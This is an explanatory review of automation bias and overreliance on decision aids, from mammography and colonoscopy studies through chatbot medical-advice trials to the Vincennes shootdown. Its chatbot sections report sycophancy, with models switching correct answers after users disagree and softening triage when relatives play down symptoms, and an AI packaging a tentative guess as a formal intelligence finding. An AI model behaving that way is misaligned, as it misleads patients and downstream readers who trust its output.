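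The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. People's stated estimates of a system's reliability can therefore be a poor guide to how much they check it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with the AI, they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many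 AI errors, but the study links the missed cancers to a measured change in where trained people looked.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

A person can look carefully at the evidence and still give the wrong answer because they start from the machine's suggestion. Psychologists call this anchoring. The person interprets the evidence in light of the suggestion and does not move far enough away from it.

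For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

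| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted the AI's wrong suggestions best. They still chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI was wrong.

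These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The gap between the two columns also includes the benefit of correct suggestions, so it is larger than the harm from wrong ones. The ratings alone do not show whether a radiologist was anchored by the suggestion or had decided to defer to it.

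Wrong advice can also mislead people when it comes from another person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar degree under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how people generally take advice when the answer is uncertain.

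Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

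Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent across all six. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about 23 points, twice the overall difference.

In the trial, flawed AI advice still influenced physicians who had taken the course. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also did not include physicians working without AI, so it does not establish that flawed advice was worse than no advice.

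### Losing track of the situation

People who control a process themselves build up a picture of it as they go. Bainbridge pointed out that operators remember the predictions and decisions they have made from the readings, including what they plan to do next, rather than the raw readings themselves. Building this picture takes time, so some operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

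Someone who only supervises an automated process makes few predictions or decisions about it. If the automation fails, they have to act before they have worked out what is happening. Researchers call this being out of the loop, and they call the lack of understanding a loss of situation awareness. Unlike a failure to check, it can affect someone who is looking at the right display but does not know how the process reached its present state.

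Automation can also hide the early stages of a fault. Bainbridge described control systems that compensate for a growing disturbance, so the readings stay normal until the system can no longer cope. Only then does the operator take over, without having seen any trend that might explain the problem.

An operator who has lost track may recover if the plant can safely run for several minutes while somebody works out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. She wrote that nobody should build a process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By her reasoning, the few seconds available in the Mountain View crash were not enough to rely on a supervisor.

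### Losing the skill

Skill loss is slower and can affect a person even when the machine is off. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years monitoring may start to control the process like a beginner. Strange readings then become harder to interpret, since they could come from a fault or from the operator's own clumsy actions.

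Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn to diagnose faults by trying ideas and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once controlled them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

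A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study was not randomised, and the patients or the time of year may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly because they had got used to a prompt. This study was the only direct evidence of skill loss that Sánchez's search found, so nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

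### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

In medicine, a wrong answer can come from a difficult case or from misplaced trust in the advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead used short puzzles with definite answers, taken from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test's questions each have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

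Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others.

People working alone answered 45.8 percent of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

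The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent measures the harm better than the 79.8 percent figure does, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong.

The experiments show that people often accept a confident answer and feel surer for having it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as evidence of a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation, but automation bias would also predict this finding, so the larger theory is not needed. The experiments also show that the effect is large on problems that most adults could check with a little arithmetic.

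Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared notes from physicians with and without a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the two sets apart and found no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot. But the comparison covered ordinary consultations and did not test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

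### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that operators become complacent when they have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, while the gauges rarely needed any. The aid neither made the work feel easier nor improved the students' tracking.

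**Time pressure.** In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. With this limit, accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20.4 to 12.1 percent.

Data from all three experiments suggest that time pressure did harm mostly by leaving people who doubted the chatbot's wrong advice too little time to work out a better answer, rather than by making people defer more. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, time pressure cut the share who rejected its answer and found the right one by about 12 points, to 6.2 percent. The share who rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about eight points.

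Studies conflict on whether experience protects people from wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found that radiologists made an incorrect diagnosis 72 percent of the time after incorrect advice, with no significant difference by experience.

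Orson Xu and colleagues published a larger study of an AI tool for skin disease in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, with nearly 800 participants. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), summarises the results. When the AI gave plain-language explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13 percent if the AI was right and fell by about 21 percent if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to it more than physicians did.

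Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. Zewe also reports that the people who performed worst without help deferred most, which suggests that skill at the task matters more than job title or years of service.

That would explain some of the conflict. An expert who can form a firm opinion from the image can compare it with the advice. On a hard case, even an expert may have no firm opinion, and checking the advice can take as much reasoning as working through the case from scratch. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no study in that review tested it. Practice with an automated system differs from skill at the job, and Parasuraman and Manzey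 found that practice alone does not remove complacency.

In a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected indications that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about what crews recall after an accident.

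Payment and feedback had a clearer effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0 percent. Even with payment and feedback, participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment does not show which helped.

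In Xu's study, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. The physicians' resistance to bad advice therefore depended partly on having thought about the case first. This is good evidence for anchoring, because only the timing of the advice changed.

The order of the system's successes and failures also affects how much people rely on it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who first saw a correct suggestion relied on the AI more than those who first saw an incorrect one. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

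### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), cited by Shaw and Nave, found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, mentions both algorithm aversion and automation bias as risks for image readers.

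Under-reliance is harder to notice than overreliance, because when a doctor ignores a correct suggestion and makes a mistake, the mistake looks like ordinary human error. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions. The trial did not measure which.

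In the Wharton puzzles, participants followed 80.3 percent of the chatbot's correct answers when they had no time limit and 67.4 percent when they had 30 seconds, although some of that difference may come from people who ran out of time. In the third experiment, participants who received feedback followed more of the chatbot's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so seeing its mistakes did not make them reject it altogether.

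However, people often don't get feedback on each answer. Parakh and Feigh studied what happens when the result comes later and has several possible causes. Twenty-six people played a naval game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score only at the end.

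Neither adviser was ideal. The score depended mostly on when players sent defenders, and they did best by sending them late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often overrode the advice and switched to attacking late, while leaving their defence much as it was.

The sample was small, and Parakh and Feigh inferred whom players blamed from what the players changed. Players could see much of the battle as it happened, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The finding is still relevant to medicine, where a missed cancer may take years to appear and several people and systems may have contributed to the error. Experience in such a job does not automatically teach people when to trust the adviser.

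### Do "complacency" and "automation bias" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two safety researchers, argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that the term "complacency" labels an operator's failure without explaining it. An investigator sees that an operator missed something, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then cites complacency as the cause. Defining the word as overconfidence or self-satisfaction only replaces one label with another. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that no observation could prove such an account wrong, and that people apply it to situations far from the ones researchers studied.

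Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that even the term "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, because it encourages organisations to retrain people or change procedures. These measures do not address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who devised the four-stage model of automation, replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure each one separately from performance, through behaviour, bodily signals or people's own ratings, so experiments can disprove a theory that uses them.

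The reply is convincing for controlled experiments, where researchers did not infer complacency merely from people's errors. Eye movements measured the mammography readers' checking independently of whether they found the cancer, and Xu's study used the order of events to predict deference.

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies more strongly to accident reports. At Tempe, investigators knew how often Uber's operator had looked away from the road, so they based their finding of complacency on more than the collision. The evidence from Williston is weaker because it shows only how rarely the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

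### When rarely checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that an operator is complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy would require. A person with several things to watch should look least often at the most reliable one. Even an operator who follows the best strategy will miss some failures, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

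Skitka's experiment shows how this could happen. A gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds if nobody responded. Suppose that a student glanced at the gauges every 17 seconds. The chance of catching an event would be

10 ÷ 17 ≈ 59 percent

and the student would miss the other 41 percent. Students with the aid did miss 41 percent of the unannounced events, though some of those were points on the map and not gauges. They could have monitored steadily throughout and still produced that result. Whether a glance every 17 seconds was too few depends on how much they would have lost by looking away from the moving target.

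The same reasoning applies to checking advice. A check is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check

If advice is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a mistake is as bad as having to do 500 extra checks, checking every case takes twice as much work as it is worth. Skipping the checks is reckless, however, if a mistake is as bad as having to do 10,000 of them.

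This is a good defence of many omission errors but a weaker defence of the commission errors in Skitka's experiment. Students knew from the aid's announcement which event to look at, and the correct instrument was on the same screen, so they could have checked with one glance.

To make this calculation, the operator must also know how often the system fails in the present conditions. Autopilot's record on roads without cross traffic, for example, doesn't show how often it will fail on a highway with junctions. And the person who decides whether to check may not suffer all the harm a mistake causes. The couple hit by George McGee's car in Key Largo had no control over how closely he watched the road.

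## What goes wrong when the adviser is a chatbot?

A pilot or radiologist deciding how far to trust a system can usually find out what it was designed to do. A chatbot's user has much less information to judge by. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), software trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible reply to almost anything a person types. The same text box accepts questions about grammar, tax and chest pain. Degani and Heymann compared cockpit modes with the user's mental model, but a chatbot has no short list of modes to compare. It also has no indicator to show when a question is beyond what the model can answer reliably.

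How often a chatbot warns users that it is not a doctor depends on the product. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, covers 855 answers from each of 27 models. The share of answers with this warning ranged from 0 to 47 percent across models. It was 19.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.4 percent for the later Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most answers suggested seeing a professional, but users can't take a missing warning as a sign that the advice is safe.

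The user also controls most of the information the system has about the case. Uber's test car detected the woman in Tempe without its operator's help, whereas a chatbot often has only the user's account. If the user doesn't know which facts matter, the chatbot may never receive them. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 20 medical questions and found that their success in retrieving the studies experts had chosen varied even with the user's stated role.

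### The trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

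Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, and most did two scenarios. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers accepted an answer if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

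They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and checked how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

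Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so the scores describe models that are now obsolete, but how the information got lost is of more lasting interest. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they had the full scenario and in about 69 percent when they had to get the facts from a participant. Participants then included one in their final answer less than 35 percent of the time. The second drop was larger, so more information was lost when people used the advice than when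 they obtained it.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

The models also misread what users typed. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number to a user in Britain.

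Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two users described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a severe headache, caused in this scenario by a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. According to Newsmax's *AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the user who wrote "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital. The other, who wrote "terrible" and could not have known that the adjective mattered, was told to lie down in a dark room.

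Users then had to pick from what the chatbot offered. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A family doctor who co-wrote the study reported in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it came up. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled the chatbot well, including one who held back a piece of information and later used it to test the suggestions.

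The trial does not explain why the control group did better at naming conditions. A health website may have an advantage because it lists a condition's warning signs whether or not the reader thinks to ask. The scenarios were also invented, and a doctor at Stanford University quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health.

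Chatbots can still help people who lack expertise. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs outperformed a comparison group without them on computer-based biology tasks. But as in the medical trial, the assisted novices scored lower on many of the tests than the models did alone.

### What people think the model knows

A model can be unsure of an answer without the user being able to tell. When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option. Researchers can read these probabilities, but the user normally sees only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the impression the text gave readers.

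They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then measured two gaps. The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy: of all the answers that somebody rates as 80 percent likely to be right, 80 percent should be right. The discrimination gap concerns telling good answers from bad ones, which they measured as

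chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one

On a scale where 50 percent is no better than guessing, the models' internal confidence scored between 75 and 78 percent, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made this worse. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in the same kind of answers with short ones, but they were no better at judging whether the answers were right. They seem to have treated length as evidence of quality.

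Plain statements of uncertainty did work. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence changed accordingly. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations.

But the participants' own answers did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to people who can check it elsewhere. It may do little for people who accept a chatbot's answer with hardly any scrutiny, as in the "cognitive surrender" experiments.

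The models in this study are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, which leaves more room for overconfidence than everyday questions would. A small comparison of newer answers suggests that laypeople still have trouble judging quality. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

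### Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with what the user believes or seems to believe, even when this makes its answers less accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes it partly to training on people's ratings of answers, and cites an earlier test in which models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

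Agreement normally counts as evidence because the other person could have disagreed. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Such a user updates their belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing new data *d* by Bayes' rule:

new belief in *h* ∝ (probability of *d* if *h* is true) × (old belief in *h*)

Testing an idea against data works if the data weren't selected to fit the idea. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives examples that fit what the user has already proposed, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

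Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. They think "any even numbers" and "even numbers rising by two" are equally likely, and they mention the second idea to the chatbot. Suppose also that one in 20 sets of even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, that set is 20 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the user's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50 to 95 percent. A second such example raises it to 99.8 percent. But if the true rule is "any even numbers", a single randomly chosen set of even numbers would have had a 95 percent chance of disproving the narrow rule.

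Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and the true rule was that all the numbers were even. Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, saw another set of numbers from the chatbot, and repeated this until they had made three guesses.

| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Present random even numbers | 29.5% |
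| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| None on how to choose the numbers | 5.9% |

The chatbot with no instructions on choosing numbers did as badly as the one told to confirm guesses, and it raised people's confidence by a similar amount. The chatbot's choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery, since participants did no worse with the chatbot told to be validating. However, the game was short and artificial, and in an ordinary conversation a user can ask for evidence against their own idea.

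Something similar can happen with medical advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the case description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion can be relevant, but a person inclined to wait and see is also likely to mention the people who agree.

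### Does it help to know how the tool works?

Sarter and Woods thought pilots needed to understand how their whole system worked. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether that kind of knowledge also helps people who use an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people with little experience of such tools to write a cover letter under time pressure. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

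The people who had seen the fuller explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they tended to accept more of its flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers think understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

Another explanation is that the planted mistakes were unusual for an LLM, which rarely misspells words, so people who had learned how such systems work may have had good reason not to look for these mistakes. The result is also fragile, because the effect went the other way in a pilot with eight people. There, 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by people with the fuller explanation had grammatical errors, compared with 22 percent for the others. The study gives reason to doubt that a general explanation of LLMs will make users more careful, but it does not show that such explanations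 do harm. To catch errors, users need to know where the particular system they are using tends to go wrong.

### How a guess comes to look like a finding

The person who asks a chatbot a question can see that the answer came from a chatbot, but people who read the answer later may not know this. Suppose a nurse asks why a patient's blood test has changed, and the chatbot suggests that two drugs may be interacting. The nurse can see that the reply was tentative and that her question contained little information. She then asks the chatbot to turn the answer into a referral letter. The chatbot uses the usual headings, describes the interaction as a finding and puts her name at the end. The specialist who reads the letter assumes that somebody has checked the patient's drugs.

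The error now affects somebody who never used the chatbot and has no reason to apply any caution they reserve for AI. Readers are somewhat justified in trusting a standard format, because writing a proper referral or intelligence report used to take training and time, and the writer would usually have looked at the evidence in the process. An LLM can produce the format without any of that work. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the plant's operators in a similar way.

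Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), says that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". Those signals, such as an unfamiliar style or an odd use of a technical term, might prompt a reader to ask questions. A false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship, revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), seems to have come about in this way. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst used AI once to reach the conclusion and again to package it as a standard report.

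There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others, mainly that case and expert opinion. No published experiment seems to have measured how much reformatting alone changes a reader's trust. A large effect is plausible because confident wording and extra length both raised trust in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, and a formal report usually has both.

### How far would better models help?

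Giving the models more medical knowledge would not have much changed the conditions that Bean's participants named, because the models alone already got 95 percent of cases right. The models had more room to improve in recommending the level of care, where they averaged 56 percent, and in avoiding misreadings such as the Australian phone number. OpenAI told CNA that its current models were significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, and made fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

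Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, although Newsmax reports that the team plans similar studies in other countries and over time. The available tests of newer systems mostly use written cases. In the ChatGPT Health test, the product recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies overall. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) counters that such failure rates depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

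In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four cases that opened with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The imaginary patient in that case had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which can be fatal. In nine of the 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. All three models were more careful when the message was "chest hurt", so their caution depended on how alarming the opening sounded.

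A short instruction to ask about urgency first reduced the nine runs to none. This suggests the models could already ask, and that their makers could change the order without making them more capable. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Each model ran each case only once per condition, so the counts are rough. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reports a larger test that found the same weakness in 11 models. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5 percent of the time, even with a short prompt to guide them.

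Chatbots can ask more questions without putting people off. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that users preferred a chatbot that asked for context. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used a structured assistant were more likely to feel prepared for a doctor's appointment than those who used a plainer chatbot. Neither result shows that users reached more accurate conclusions about their health.

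A model that asked better questions could recover much of what users leave out, but not symptoms they haven't noticed. Giving one clear recommendation could also reduce the difficulty of choosing between suggestions. But a user with no medical knowledge would then have even less to compare it with, and would be worse off when it was wrong. Sycophancy depends more on how companies train a model than on its knowledge. A more capable model would put fewer false claims into reports, but readers would still be unable to tell where a claim came from or whether anyone had checked it.

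Simulations can't show how much of the problem remains. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the people had. The LLMs' performance on each scenario was also unrelated to the people's performance on it.

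## How have such errors led to mistaken uses of force?

Armed forces use decision support to identify aircraft, ships and buildings. A mistake can kill people who never used the system and do not know that anyone is relying on it. Official inquiries have explained two such cases, from 1988 and 2003, in some detail. Two more happened in 2026, and most public information about them comes from anonymous officials.

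### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but it was climbing along a civilian air route on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed the crew combined information from radar and other sensors. It also recorded what it detected, so investigators could compare the record with the crew's memories. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the airliner had climbed continuously until a missile hit it.

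The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

#### How the airliner became an F-14

An aircraft's transponder answers radio signals with a code. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But about three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use. The code matched one that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14.

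The code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 on his screen, but his equipment picked up replies from a particular area, which he had to move by hand. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship while the reception area stayed near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

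This was an interface error. The supervisor thought he was reading the selected aircraft's reply, but the equipment was picking up replies from elsewhere. The ship's main computer matched each reply to an aircraft, and for Flight 655 it held only the Mode III code.

Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the aircraft on a large shared screen. People looking at the screen saw this conclusion but no sign that it rested on one brief reply. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

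The ship broadcast repeated warnings, and the crew took the lack of a reply as evidence of hostility. The investigators thought the airline's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the emergency frequency. They also found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was trying to contact.

#### Why the crew reported a descent

The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but its current altitude appeared only as a number on individual consoles. An operator therefore had to remember an earlier reading to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The table compares the ship's record with what three operators later recalled.

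| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's record | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, made the most insistent reports. He feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone from the aircraft, so he repeatedly announced that it was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console, but he trusted the reports and passed them on. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but had let the aircraft come closer. He ordered the launch less than a minute after the aircraft came within the range where he had to decide.

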